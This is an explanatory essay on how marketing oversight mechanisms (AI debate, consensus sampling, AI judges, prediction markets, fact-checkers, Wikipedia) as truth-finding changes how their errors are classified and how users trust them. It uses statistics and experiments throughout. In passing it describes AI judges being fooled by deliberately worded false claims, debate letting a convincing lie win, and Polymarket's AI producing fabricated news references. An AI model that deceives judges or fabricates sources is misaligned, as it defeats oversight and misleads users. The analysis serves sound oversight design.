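# How marketing an oversight mechanism as truth-finding changes the way its failures are handled

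## What it means to sell oversight as truth-finding

An oversight mechanism is a procedure for checking claims, decisions or AI outputs that the person relying on them cannot check alone. A newspaper reader cannot audit a government's budget figures and relies on a fact-checker. An investor cannot examine every loan behind a bond and relies on a credit rating. A hospital that uses an AI system to summarise medical research cannot reread every paper, and may rely on a second AI system to check the first. The operator of such a mechanism also has to tell the public what it is. Some operators give a truth-finding description, which says that the mechanism finds or reveals what is true. Others give a procedural description, which says what the mechanism does, for example as a game with rules or a statistical method with an error rate, without promising that the result is true. The two descriptions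 may be applied to identical mechanisms. The question is whether the choice between them changes what the operator does after a mistake, how far users go on trusting the output, and how courts and regulators respond.

### One checker, three descriptions

An imaginary checker reads factual claims and marks each one true or false. Two AI models argue over each claim, and a third picks the winner. Over a long run, 95 per cent of the verdicts are right, so at 1,000 claims a week, about 50 verdicts are wrong. One of them marks a true statement about the safe dose of a medicine as false.

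Suppose the operator has advertised that the checker "finds the truth". The user had no reason to look the dose up elsewhere, and on hearing of the mistake cannot tell whether it is a rare slip or a sign that the checker is worthless. The engineer assumes that a wrong verdict must be a malfunction and looks for a bug that may not exist. The regulator sees a product that did not do what the seller promised and asks whether the advertising was misleading.

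Suppose the advertisement instead read "two sides argue and a judge picks a winner". Most people know that the better arguer sometimes wins with the worse case, so users may seek a second opinion, but they won't know how often they need one. The engineer checks whether both sides had their turn and whether the judge read the whole exchange. If so, the rules were followed, and the engineer may close the case without correcting the false verdict. A regulator also has little to object to, since a wrong verdict from a properly run contest doesn't contradict the advertisement.

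If the mechanism is described as "wrong about once in 20", the user can decide that it is accurate enough for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose. The engineer can count the errors and see that 50 in a week is ordinary and 120 is not. The regulator can ask for the records and check the figure. However, an operator can also dismiss any single error as one of the expected 50, even when it comes from a fault worth fixing.

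### Truth, error and breakdown

Saying that a mechanism is "right 95 per cent of the time" presupposes ground truth, the later or independent fact that shows whether an output was correct, such as the count after an election or the pharmacology behind the dose. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) includes ground truth in its mathematical model of debate as a function that measures how far an answer deviates from the truth. For many questions, this is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an incorrect one. The outcome of a debate is the answer whose debater earns the higher reward, and the debate's error is that answer's deviation from the truth. Because the model defines winning separately from being true, a designer can study the gap between them. Outside a model, ground truth is often late, expensive or unavailable, which is usually why somebody wanted an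 oversight mechanism.

A mechanism is truth-tracking if it gives one answer when a claim is true and another when it is false, reliably enough for the use in question. The idea has a precedent in Robert Nozick's 1981 account of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Nozick proposed that a person knows something only if it is true, they believe it, they would not believe it if it were false, and they would believe it if it were true. A mechanism can be highly accurate without tracking truth. If 950 of 1,000 claims are true, a mechanism that marks every claim "true" is right 95 per cent of the time but catches none of the 50 false claims.

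An error rate also depends on which cases are counted. Philosophers call this the generality problem. Any single judgement belongs to many broader and narrower types, each with its own reliability. A checker that gets all of 800 sports results and 150 of 200 medical claims right scores 95 per cent overall, but a patient using it to check medical claims faces an error rate of one in four.

When a mechanism's error rate is known, its mistakes can be divided into two kinds. An expected error is a wrong output of the kind and frequency that the rate predicts. A breakdown is a run of errors that the rate does not predict, because one of the mechanism's assumptions has failed. For example, people may have learned to word false claims so that the judging model accepts them. A single wrong verdict looks the same in either case, so telling the two apart takes statistics. In incident response, the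 operator detects the failure, classifies it, corrects the output, discloses the mistake, finds the cause and changes the system. The way the mechanism was described matters most when the operator classifies the failure. An operator who promised truth has no respectable way to call an error expected, while one who published an error rate may be tempted to call every error expected.

The corresponding term for users is calibrated trust, meaning reliance that matches how often the mechanism is right. It adapts an idea from research on automation. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) treats trust as an attitude and reliance as the behaviour that may follow from it, and defines calibration as the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities. In one example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step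 in after a navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the system's capabilities, as when some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

### Three claims in one slogan

Marketing tends to conflate three claims that require different evidence. The first, that *this output is true*, concerns one verdict, and ground truth for that case settles it. The second, that *the procedure is independent and objective*, concerns conduct, so testing it means inspecting who pays, who picks the questions, and whether anyone can pressure the judge. The third, that *the long-run error rate is x*, concerns many verdicts, so testing it takes a large scored sample. None of these claims implies another, since an independent checker with an excellent record can still be wrong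 about the claim at hand, and a correct verdict can come from a checker who was bribed.

Tarek Mansour, chief executive of the prediction market Kalshi, supplies all three. Free Systems' *Building the truth machine* quotes him as saying that "people don't lie with their money", which is a point about procedure, since traders who bet against their own beliefs expect to lose. He adds that such markets replace "debate and subjectivity with markets and accuracy", a claim of objectivity that implies a low error rate without giving one. The name for the whole system, a "truth machine", is a promise about its output.

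Other operators combine these claims differently. Elon Musk wrote that Grokipedia, an encyclopedia produced with AI, would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude" in accuracy and other qualities, a claim that sounds measurable but includes no error rate. Tuquero (2025), in *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*, compares that promise with the site's sourcing and finds less care than at Wikipedia. PolitiFact, the fact-checking site that published Tuquero's article, tells prospective donors that its only agenda is to publish the truth, which implies both that it is independent and that what it publishes is true. Combining the claims matters after a failure because the operator can answer a complaint that one verdict was false by saying that the process is independent.

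### The mechanisms and their older relatives

People describe four newer mechanisms as truth-finding, or easily could. One is debate, in which two AI systems each answer a question and argue for their answers before a judge, typically a human, who decides which is stronger. Kovařík and Carey treat debate as a zero-sum game, in which one side gains exactly what the other loses, and warn that on some questions a convincing lie can beat the correct answer.

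Consensus mechanisms put the same question to several models and favour what the models agree on. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) proposes an algorithm that abstains, returning no output, when it finds too little agreement.

Forecast aggregation combines many estimates of an event's likelihood into one probability. A prediction market does this by having people trade contracts that pay a dollar if the event happens. The University of Michigan's *Prediction Markets as "Truth Machines"* (2026) explains that the price can therefore serve as the traders' combined expectation.

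Automated fact-checking uses software to find evidence about a claim and issue a verdict or a note. When the process is fully automated, no person looks at the claim before the software publishes the verdict.

The public record of how these mechanisms fail is still short. Opinion polls, credit ratings and human fact-checks have decades of public failures behind them, and their operators have had to explain those failures to customers, inquiries and judges. An election shows on a fixed date how accurate the polls were. Defaults do the same for credit ratings, more slowly, and fact-checkers publish corrections. Polls and AI judges go wrong for largely different reasons, but their operators are in much the same position afterwards, having made a public promise and then a visible mistake.

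### For and against the language of truth

One argument for truth-finding language is that a procedure needs a purpose, and a goal that everyone can read gives staff a reason to change rules that work against it. An operator who promises only that two sides will argue has kept the promise however often the wrong side wins. Kovařík and Carey compare debate designs by how far the winning answer is from the truth, and they call a design with no such gap "truth-promoting".

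Selling oversight as truth-finding also gives outsiders a standard to hold the operator to. Shayne Coplan, chief executive of the prediction market Polymarket, calls it a "global truth machine", and journalists have measured the company against the phrase. Columbia Journalism Review's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports an analysis by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, which found the site's AI-generated news timelines full of errors, including references to news stories that do not exist. Popular Information's *The "truth machine" is lying to you* contrasts the phrase with a post from an official Polymarket account that falsely claimed babies in the United States receive 72 injections. Neither finding concerns the accuracy of the market's prices. Both would embarrass any company, though probably less if it called itself a betting site.

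A third critic tested the accuracy of the forecasts. Coplan has also called Polymarket "the most accurate thing we have", and Karvetski, in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, reports that a panel of professional forecasters did better on central bank forecasts. Karvetski works for the company that runs the panel, and central banks are one topic among many. Still, anyone with both sets of forecasts can check whether Polymarket is "most accurate", while nobody can score "truth machine", so the operator was easier to hold to account when the wording was closer to an error rate.

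The main objection is that truth-finding language leaves out the error rate, which users need to decide how much to rely on the output. An operator could say that a checker "finds the truth" whether it errs once in 20 times or once in three. Operators may also be harder to hold accountable in court than in the press. US law may protect them by treating the claim as puffery, a boast too vague for any reasonable customer to rely on, or as protected opinion, a judgement that nobody can prove false.

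Kalai and colleagues illustrate the alternative by proving that the chance of an unsafe output from their algorithm is at most R times the average for the s safest models in the group. The operator chooses R and s. If the safest models average one unsafe output in a million and R is 10, the bound is one in 100,000. They add that the method "does not ensure safe outputs", because if every model in the group produces unsafe outputs for a given prompt, so will the algorithm. Their guarantee concerns safety, not truth, and would have little marketing appeal, but it includes a numerical bound, a condition and a stated way to fail.

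The two cases conflict less than they seem to. An operator can say both that the aim is truth and that the checker is wrong about once in every 20 claims of a given kind. The conflict arises when the slogan has room for only one of these statements and the operator leaves out the error rate.

### Wikipedia's "verifiability, not truth"

Wikipedia explicitly declined to describe its oversight as truth-finding. For years its policy on sources included the sentence "The threshold for inclusion in Wikipedia is verifiability, not truth." Verifiability meant that readers could trace a statement to a reliable published source. Simson Garfinkel's *Wikipedia and the Meaning of Truth* (MIT Technology Review, 2008) dates the policy to August 2003 and explains that because anybody could edit, volunteers couldn't tell whether a person correcting an article was an expert or a vandal, so they asked everyone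 for a publication. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier kept removing the claim that he was a film director from the article about him, and other editors kept restoring it. They accepted the correction after the website Edge published his essay complaining about it.

The historian Timothy Messer-Kruse waited longer to get a Wikipedia article changed. The article, on Chicago's Haymarket bombing of 1886, said that the prosecution had offered "no evidence" connecting the defendants with the bomb. Messer-Kruse, who had published research on the trial, deleted that line in 2009. Bowling Green State University's *Wikipedia experience sparks national debate* (2012), which is his employer's account of his side of the story, says an editor reversed the change within minutes. When he cited trial testimony, an editor answered with the rule against giving a minority view undue weight. He tried again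 two years later, after publishing a book on the trial, and the edits lasted five minutes. The line disappeared only after he described the affair in *The Chronicle of Higher Education* in February 2012.

Little had gone wrong by the procedural standard. Editors who follow the published majority will be mistaken whenever the majority is, so this kind of error was expected, and editors had no reason under the rule to treat it as an incident. The rule did not promise truth, but it also did not include an estimate of how often such errors occur.

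Some editors concluded that the wording was at fault. In an October 2011 discussion, preserved at Wikipedia's *User:Crazynas/verifiability rfc* (2011), one complained that the wording presented "published falsehood" as perfectly fine and wanted the policy to require veracity as well as verifiability. Wikipedia's explanatory essay *Verifiable but not false* calls that a misreading, because editors may not knowingly repeat a mistake even if five reliable sources make it. The phrase later moved from the body of Wikipedia's verifiability policy to a note on its former wording. The rule remains, so an editor who is sure that something is true must still find it in a reliable published source before adding it.

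Readers may never have noticed the disclaimer. Garfinkel argues that Wikipedia's standard for inclusion had become, in practice, the standard of truth for most people who look things up with a search engine. This is an essayist's judgement, not a survey finding, but it suggests a limit to what any operator can achieve by careful wording. *The Truth of Wikipedia* (Tkacz, 2012) likewise denies that the project escaped truth by replacing it with neutrality. Even Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, praised it as "human-vetted knowledge" when asked about Grokipedia at a summit in New Delhi, according to Gizmodo's *An Unbothered Jimmy Wales Calls Grokipedia a Cartoon Imitation of Wikipedia*. "Human-vetted" describes a procedure, but "knowledge" also implies truth, since on the usual philosophical account nobody can know something false.

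## How to tell an expected error from a breakdown

After the imaginary checker marks a true statement about a medicine's dose as false, somebody first has to notice the error. A pharmacist may complain, or the operator's staff may recheck a random sample of verdicts. Random checks are better for counting errors, because people complain mostly about those that affect them. The operator then classifies the failure as an expected error or a breakdown. Next, it corrects the wrong verdict and, if possible, informs the people who have already read it. It also discloses to everyone else what went wrong and which other verdicts may have the same fault. Finally, it looks for causes, such as an outdated dosing table, and redesigns the system to prevent them from producing more errors.

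Official US guidance on cybersecurity follows a similar order. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) advises organisations to monitor their systems, analyse suspicious events and declare an incident when events meet predefined criteria. Staff then judge how serious the incident is, look for its root cause and notify the people affected. If someone decides that an event is not an incident, most of the later work does not happen.

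The guidance is about hackers rather than advertising, but the same dependence explains why a public description of the mechanism matters most when the operator classifies a failure. However the mechanism is described, the operator can correct one verdict once the pharmacology is clear. Whether anyone then looks for a cause depends on what kind of failure the operator thinks it was, and a single wrong verdict isn't enough to tell. With little evidence and customers waiting for an answer, the operator is likely to rely on what it has already told them about errors.

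### Counting the errors

Suppose the checker now issues 10,000 verdicts a week, each with a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and that errors are independent of one another. The average week then has 10,000 × 0.05 = 500 errors. The weekly total follows a binomial distribution, so its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 22. A total of 510 is unremarkable, since about one week in three would be at least that bad by chance. A total of 600 is a breakdown, because it is 4.6 standard deviations above the average and a week at least that bad would happen by chance only a few times in a million.

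For totals in between, the operator needs a limit. Factories use control charts, which plot results over time between an upper and a lower limit. *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* gives the standard formula for a proportion, which puts the limits three standard deviations either side of the average. For the checker, the limits would be 435 and 565 errors. Comparisons between hospitals often use two sets of limits. Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2023) explain in *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* that a hospital gets an "alert" if its death rate is above the range that chance would produce 95 per cent of the time, and an "alarm" if it is above the 99.8 per cent range. The checker would reach those levels at about 543 and 567 errors.

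The weekly total can look normal while one part of the system has failed. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 verdicts concern drug doses and 40 of those are wrong, when the error rate predicts 10. The dose verdicts have broken down, even if the total is only 510 errors. But checking many categories also produces false alarms. With 100 categories and 95 per cent limits, about five will fall outside their limits by chance, so staff should read the verdicts in a suspicious category or wait for a second week's figures. A coding error, like the one the rating agency Moody's found in one of its models, is a breakdown regardless of the number of wrong verdicts.

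### When errors come in clusters

Real errors are seldom independent. The checker may assess 20 claims from one speech using the same misread document, and get many of them wrong together. Suppose that verdicts come in clusters of n, and that ρ (rho) is the correlation between errors in the same cluster. The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then larger by a factor of

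1 + (n − 1)ρ.

The 1 is the verdict's own contribution, and each of the n − 1 other verdicts in its cluster adds ρ. If ρ is 0, the factor is 1 and the earlier calculation still holds. If ρ is 1, all the verdicts in a cluster are right or wrong together and the factor is n, so the error rate across 10,000 verdicts in clusters of 20 varies as much as it would across 500 independent verdicts.

With clusters of 20 and a ρ of 0.2, the factor is 4.8. The standard deviation grows by the square root of that, from 22 to 48. A week with 600 errors is now only 2.1 standard deviations above the average, and would occur by chance about once every 50 weeks. That justifies a closer look but no longer proves a breakdown.

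Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured ρ for AI models acting as judges. A cluster here is the votes that different models cast on the same item. Among ten judges built from smaller open-weight models, the average correlation was 0.206, which gives a factor of 2.85, so the ten votes carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The table applies these figures to the checker, assuming its 10,000 verdicts are individual votes, each still with a 5 per cent chance of error. This is only an illustration, since the ten smaller judges were wrong more than a third of the time.

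| How the 10,000 verdicts are grouped | Variance factor | Standard deviation | Distance of 600 errors above the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 1 | 22 | 4.6 standard deviations |
| Three leading models per claim, ρ = 0.56 | 2.12 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Ten smaller judges per claim, ρ = 0.206 | 2.85 | 37 | 2.7 |
| 20 related claims per cluster, ρ = 0.2 | 4.8 | 48 | 2.1 |
| 50 related claims per cluster, ρ = 0.2 | 10.8 | 72 | 1.4 |

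Ignoring the clusters leads to false findings. In up to 28 per cent of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, one system was significantly better than another when the test treated every vote as independent, but not when it treated each item as a single observation.

An operator can also abuse the factor by choosing ρ after a bad week to make almost any total look like noise, so the estimate has to come from earlier, ordinary weeks. A misread document that causes 20 errors is worth fixing even if the total stays within its limits.

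### Two ways to mishandle a failure

An operator can excuse a breakdown as an expected error, or treat an expected error as a scandal. The statistician W. Edwards Deming described two similar mistakes in management. According to Lean Blog's *Two Kinds of Mistakes* (2025), the first is blaming a "special cause", meaning something out of the ordinary, for a problem that is part of the system. The second is blaming the system for a problem that has a special cause. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns leaders against both.

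Treating ordinary variation as a scandal can look diligent. Hunter's *Knowledge of Variation* describes managers who respond to an ordinary bad result by firing "the unlucky sap who was sitting at their desk". A few months later, the system produces the same result with someone else in the job. Deming estimated that 94 per cent of causes belong to the system. Reacting to each result separately, which Deming's followers call tampering, can also make results worse. An engineer who adjusts the checker after every complaint may cause it to accept the dose claim it wrongly rejected, along with several false ones.

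Excusing a breakdown causes the operator less trouble at first, but the errors continue. No limit prevents both this mistake and the opposite one, treating an expected error as a breakdown. *Impact of process tampering on variation* explains that reducing one mistake increases the other, and that Walter Shewhart designed the control chart to keep both reasonably low. Suppose the errors are again independent and the checker's error rate rises from 5 to 5.5 per cent. A limit three standard deviations above the old average would catch the change in only about one week in four, but would raise a false alarm only once in about 700 normal weeks. A limit of two standard deviations would catch it in about six weeks out of ten, but would raise a false alarm roughly every 40 normal weeks.

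Wide control limits can hide differences in death rates between hospital units. Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, studied about 760,000 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units between 2013 and 2023. They compared the odds of death for similar patients in pairs of randomly chosen units. Even in years when units were inside the narrow 95 per cent limits, the odds were typically 13 per cent higher in the worse unit of a pair. With the wider limits that registries often use, the gap was about 20 per cent. Some units stayed near the top of the permitted range year after year, which a test of one year at a time misses. A high death rate does not prove poor care, but it warrants an inspection that a unit labelled "in control" may never get.

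Termorshuizen and colleagues write that registries often hesitate to use narrower limits because a public label of "outlier" can damage a hospital's reputation and lead to staff losing their jobs. They offer this explanation without testing it. If it is right, the public meaning of a label affects where an organisation draws the line between noise and failure, before anyone looks at a particular case.

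### Which description should encourage which mistake

An operator that has promised truth can't easily call an error expected, so it is likely to treat even random errors as scandals. It will dispute that the output was wrong or, when that is impossible, blame one person or one fault and announce a fix. Critics are likely to overreact too. Before an error becomes public, the same promise gives the operator a reason to correct it quietly. A real breakdown may then go unreported, which is worse than a scandal over an expected error.

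An operator with a published error rate will probably make the opposite mistake and treat a breakdown as expected error. It may keep citing the 500 errors it expected when there are 600. Outsiders can check this excuse if the operator also publishes its error counts. If the mechanism is described only by its rules, they have no rate to check against, so breakdowns that involve no broken rule will probably last longest.

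These predictions can be tested against the records of polling, credit ratings and fact-checking. Pollsters publish margins of error and hold inquiries after bad misses, so they ought to be good at telling expected errors from breakdowns. If they cite the margin after a miss far outside it, they are using it as an excuse. If operators with similar finances and legal risks respond to failures in the same way regardless of what they promised, the wording of the promise probably matters little.

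### How long ground truth takes

The operator can only count errors that it can recognise. Recognising one takes days for a final election poll but may take years for a credit rating. Even then, a single default doesn't show that a low-risk rating was wrong, because a few low-risk borrowers are bound to default. For a contested claim, such as whether a new policy caused a fall in crime, nobody may ever know the answer. A fact-checker can compare its verdicts with those of an expert panel, but this only measures how often it disagrees with the panel, which may itself be wrong.

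A breakdown is easier to excuse and does more damage when errors are slow to come to light. If the imaginary checker's errors took three years to surface, it would issue about 1.5 million more verdicts before anyone could count the errors from the first bad week. Until then, the operator would have only its own description of the checker and its confidence in the procedure to go on. The choice of description should therefore matter most where ground truth takes longest to arrive.

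### Error budgets and post-mortems

Some software engineers plan for failure from the start. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how Google keeps large online services running, argues against aiming for perfect reliability, because the last fractions of a per cent cost too much and users hardly notice them. Managers instead set a target, and the failures it permits form an "error budget". A service that handles 2.5 million requests a day with a target of 99.99 per cent may fail 250 of them. Developers may release new features until the budget is used up, and then releases stop while staff work on reliability.

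Thurgood's *Example Error Budget Policy* (2018) turns this into written rules for an example game service. If the service exceeds its error budget over four weeks, the team halts all changes except urgent repairs and security fixes. If a single incident uses more than 20 per cent of the budget, the team must write a post-mortem, an account of what happened and why, even if the total is within budget. The policy also covers miscategorised errors, and the chief technology officer settles disputes. For the checker, a similar rule would require an investigation whenever one cause produced more than 100 of the week's 500 permitted errors, so the operator could not excuse that cause as part of the average.

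An error budget is a management limit, not a statistical test. If the checker's budget were exactly 500 errors, the count would exceed it by chance in about half of all weeks, so the operator would have to allow some margin. The budget also counts every failure equally unless somebody decides otherwise, although Google points out that a missing profile picture does far less harm than showing a user's private contacts to a stranger. In an example from Google Cloud, one outage uses 70 per cent of a 30-day budget and other errors push the total over the limit, but the policy requires no further escalation if engineers judge that kind of fault to be rare or adequately dealt with. The policy is designed to favour faster development, but that discretion would also let an operator excuse a breakdown.

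Google's *Postmortem Culture* recommends deciding in advance which events require a post-mortem, so that nobody negotiates over it afterwards, and looking for causes without blaming individuals. In a post on Kitchen Soap (2013), John Allspaw of the online marketplace Etsy explains that engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers know less about how people really do the work, and the hidden weakness causes another failure. Engineers still have to explain their mistake and help to prevent the next one. An operator who has promised truth may find blameless post-mortems harder to adopt, because a broken promise prompts customers to ask who was responsible.

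Google credits its post-mortems with reducing outages, but offers no comparison with similar companies that don't use them. Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, in *AI in SRE*, still describe error budgets as an industry standard, and warn that monitoring software can easily mistake an ordinary shift in traffic for a failure. Failures are harder to detect in oversight mechanisms, because a false verdict looks just like a true one until somebody checks it, whereas software can usually detect a failed request at once. Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition*, include a chapter on major outages in which no single component fails. A debate fails in the same way when everyone follows the rules and the false answer wins.

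### Why the comparison is difficult

Operators choose how to describe their mechanisms, and the reasons for that choice may also affect how they handle failures. A company that sells to the public may promise truth to attract customers and hide errors to keep them. The promise and the secrecy would then go together without one causing the other. Lawyers who fear a lawsuit may likewise both tone down the advertising and restrict what staff admit after a failure. Sometimes the failure comes first, and an embarrassed operator adopts humbler language.

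Competition and revenue also change how much error a company accepts. When choosing a reliability target, Google considers what users expect, whether they pay and what competitors provide. For its office software, it might promise business customers 99.9 per cent availability, with penalties in the contract if it falls short. It set a lower target for YouTube after buying it in 2006, because adding features quickly mattered more there. Google would have responded differently to the same outage in each service for commercial reasons, however it marketed them.

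Polls and credit ratings are described differently, but they also differ in who pays for them, who can sue and how soon their accuracy can be checked, so comparing them gives only weak evidence about the effect of the description. Better evidence would come from an operator that changed its description while its business stayed the same, or that described one mechanism differently to customers and to judges. The effect on users' trust is easier to isolate than the effect on operators, because researchers can randomise the description a user reads but not what companies promise.

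## How a description changes users' trust before and after an error

The closest experimental test of how a description affects users' trust used a chatbot for booking travel. Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, told participants that the bot was "modeled after" a toddler, an inexperienced teenager, a shrewd travel executive or a trained professional travel assistant. A control group read no comparison. Participants then chatted with the bot to choose flights and a hotel for a holiday. Trained customer-support workers actually typed the replies, without knowing which description each participant had read, so the service was equally good in every group.

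The analysis covered 140 people, who rated the bot on five-point scales. Before the chat, those who had read a low-competence description (the toddler or the teenager) rated its expected usability at 2.41, compared with 3.10 among those who had read a high-competence description (the executive or the professional). After the chat, the order reversed. The low-competence groups rated its usability at 4.02 and their intention to keep using it at 4.25, while the high-competence groups gave it 3.58 and 3.42. The bot exceeded both sets of usability expectations, but it exceeded the low ones by more.

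In a second study, with 120 recruits and five metaphors, only the most extreme metaphor, the toddler, made much difference. Intention to adopt was 4.42 for the toddler and 3.35 for the trained professional, and the other four metaphors did not differ significantly from one another.

These results carry over to oversight mechanisms only in part. A traveller can see whether a hotel has the spa they asked for, but someone who relies on a fact-checker usually can't see whether the verdict is right. The ratings also measure how much people liked the bot, not whether their trust was calibrated. And the "toddler" description won better ratings by underselling a service run by professionals, which is no more accurate than overselling it.

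### What users do with a stated accuracy

An honest operator might publish something more like an accuracy figure than a metaphor. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked 1,994 people to predict, for 40 real speed dates, whether one person wanted to see the other again. After each guess, participants saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some read nothing about the model's accuracy, and others read that it had been right 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the time on earlier data. The researchers made all four figures true by building four models that had those accuracies on the earlier data but made identical predictions for the 40 dates. Halfway through, they told all participants that the model had predicted 80 per cent of the first 20 dates correctly.

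Before that screen, people who disagreed with the model switched to its answer more often if they had read 90 or 95 per cent than if they had read 60 per cent, 70 per cent or nothing. The stated figure accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in switching before the screen and 1.4 per cent after it. Paying people for correct answers made no detectable difference.

Two further experiments varied the accuracy that people observed. In one, with 757 new participants, a stated accuracy of 90 rather than 60 per cent still raised trust after people saw the model score 100 per cent, but had no detectable effect after they saw it score 55 per cent. The other, with 1,042 different participants, used a wider gap of 50 against 90 per cent, and the stated accuracy affected trust even after people saw the model perform poorly. Observed accuracy changed trust whichever figure people had read.

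Yin and colleagues then did an exploratory analysis of how individuals' trust in the model changed during the first two experiments. People seemed to compare the model's score with their own and trust it more if it had scored higher, except when it had fallen far below its stated accuracy. That exception is what one would expect if falling short of a stated accuracy reduces trust more than the errors alone would.

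Users of an oversight mechanism rarely get feedback on its accuracy. While they wait for ground truth, they are like the speed-dating participants in the first half of the experiment, when the stated figure had about four times as much influence as in the second half.

Users also don't fully accept a stated accuracy figure. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built an email assistant that highlighted requests for meetings. People expected it to be right about 75 per cent of the time, so the researchers set its accuracy at 50 per cent to disappoint them. In the first study, which analysed data from 116 people, participants who saw a dial giving the accuracy as 50 per cent still expected about 68 per cent, compared with 79 per cent among those who had not seen the dial.

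A second study analysed data from 325 people, who handled 20 emails with one of two versions of the assistant. Both versions made ten mistakes. Users estimated accuracy at about 71 per cent for the version that mostly highlighted sentences that were not requests, and about 58 per cent for the version that mostly missed real requests. The gap may exist because a false highlight is easy to ignore, while a missed request means scheduling the meeting by hand.

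Preparing users for mistakes raised acceptance only for the version of the assistant that missed requests. People who had first seen the dial, some worked examples or a slider for adjusting the assistant's sensitivity gave that version an acceptance rating of 5.23 out of 7, against 4.56 from people with no preparation. Preparation made no significant difference for the version that users already thought fairly accurate. The slider had the clearest effect of the three and the dial a weak one, although the researchers had chosen the assistant's mistakes in advance, so the slider didn't change them. Kocielnik and colleagues had made users more forgiving without improving how well they did the task, and an operator could do the same for an unreliable checker.

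### When a confident statement turns out to be wrong

In November 2020, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a Covid-19 vaccine (*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, 2022). Half read a confident statement, "I can confirm that the vaccine is 60% effective." The other half read that it was between 50 and 70 per cent effective, that the data did not allow a more precise estimate and that some things might still be unknown. Both groups then read that, according to the best available research, the vaccine was closer to 40 per cent effective.

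At first, readers of the two announcements were equally trusting and equally willing to be vaccinated. After the contradiction, trust fell in both groups, but it was 0.34 standard deviations lower among those who had read the confident version, a small to moderate difference. Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, although the resulting gap between the groups was not quite significant. Because the announcements differed in several ways (for example, one said the vaccine "will" reduce infections, the other that it "hopefully" would), the experiment can't show which wording caused the larger drops.

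In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* (2024), Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave 2,165 British adults an estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness. Some also saw a confidence interval, a range that allows for the limits of the data. An update then reported results worse than the estimate but just inside the interval. Adding the interval did not significantly reduce belief in the original figures or willingness to have the vaccine, and people who had seen it reacted less badly to the update.

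The two experiments test different kinds of failure. In one, the result fell inside the published range, which is like an expected error, so people who had seen the range were right to stay fairly calm. In the study by Batteux and colleagues, the result was 40 per cent, outside the range of 50 to 70. That is closer to a breakdown, yet the cautious announcement still protected trust. This is good for a health service with a useful vaccine, but it is a warning for oversight mechanisms, because a general admission of uncertainty may preserve trust that the operator ought to lose.

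Weather forecasters have published probabilities for longer. LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), in *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, suggest that such forecasts might seem more correct, and so earn more trust, because the weather often falls within the predicted range. Stedtnitz and colleagues report that in experiments Joslyn and LeClerc published in 2012, stating the uncertainty led people to take precautions more often when they were justified and less often when they weren't. This is stronger evidence for calibrated trust than a satisfaction rating, because it concerns decisions. But weather forecasts are an easy case, because people learn the outcome the next day.

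How an operator expresses uncertainty also affects users' trust. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite work by van der Bles and others in which a verbal statement of uncertainty reduced trust in both the figures and their source, while a numerical range did not. They also report that people react worst when the uncertainty comes from experts disagreeing. Debate between AI systems shows users disagreement, so describing a checker as "two sides argue and a judge picks a winner" could reduce trust in the operator more than describing the same checker as "wrong about once in 20", even when both descriptions are true.

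### From expectation to reliance

Most of these findings fit the expectation-confirmation model. A description gives the user an expectation, which the user then compares with what happens. A shortfall, called negative disconfirmation, lowers satisfaction and willingness to continue using the system. Before changing how much they rely on the system, users also have to decide what caused the error. It could be bad luck, a fault in the system or a dishonest operator, and each justifies a different response.

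A sharp loss of trust after one error can be quite reasonable. Suppose that Anna and Ben both use the imaginary checker, which is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Each thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the checker is a bad one that gets 20 per cent of claims wrong, and a 90 per cent chance that it is as good as advertised. Anna has read that it "finds the truth", and takes this to mean one error in 1,000. Ben has read that it is wrong about once in 20. The first verdict that either of them can check turns out to be false. Bayes' rule, which reweights each possibility by how likely it made the event, gives the chance that the checker is still as good as advertised:

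Anna: (0.9 × 0.001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.04

Ben: (0.9 × 0.05) ÷ (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.69

Anna now expects an error rate of 19 per cent, up from about 2 per cent, so she goes from trusting the checker too much to trusting it far too little. Ben's expectation rises from 6.5 per cent to just under 10, so he stays closer than Anna to the real rate of 5 per cent. But if the checker had broken down and were getting 20 per cent of claims wrong, Anna would now be nearly right and Ben would be slow to notice.

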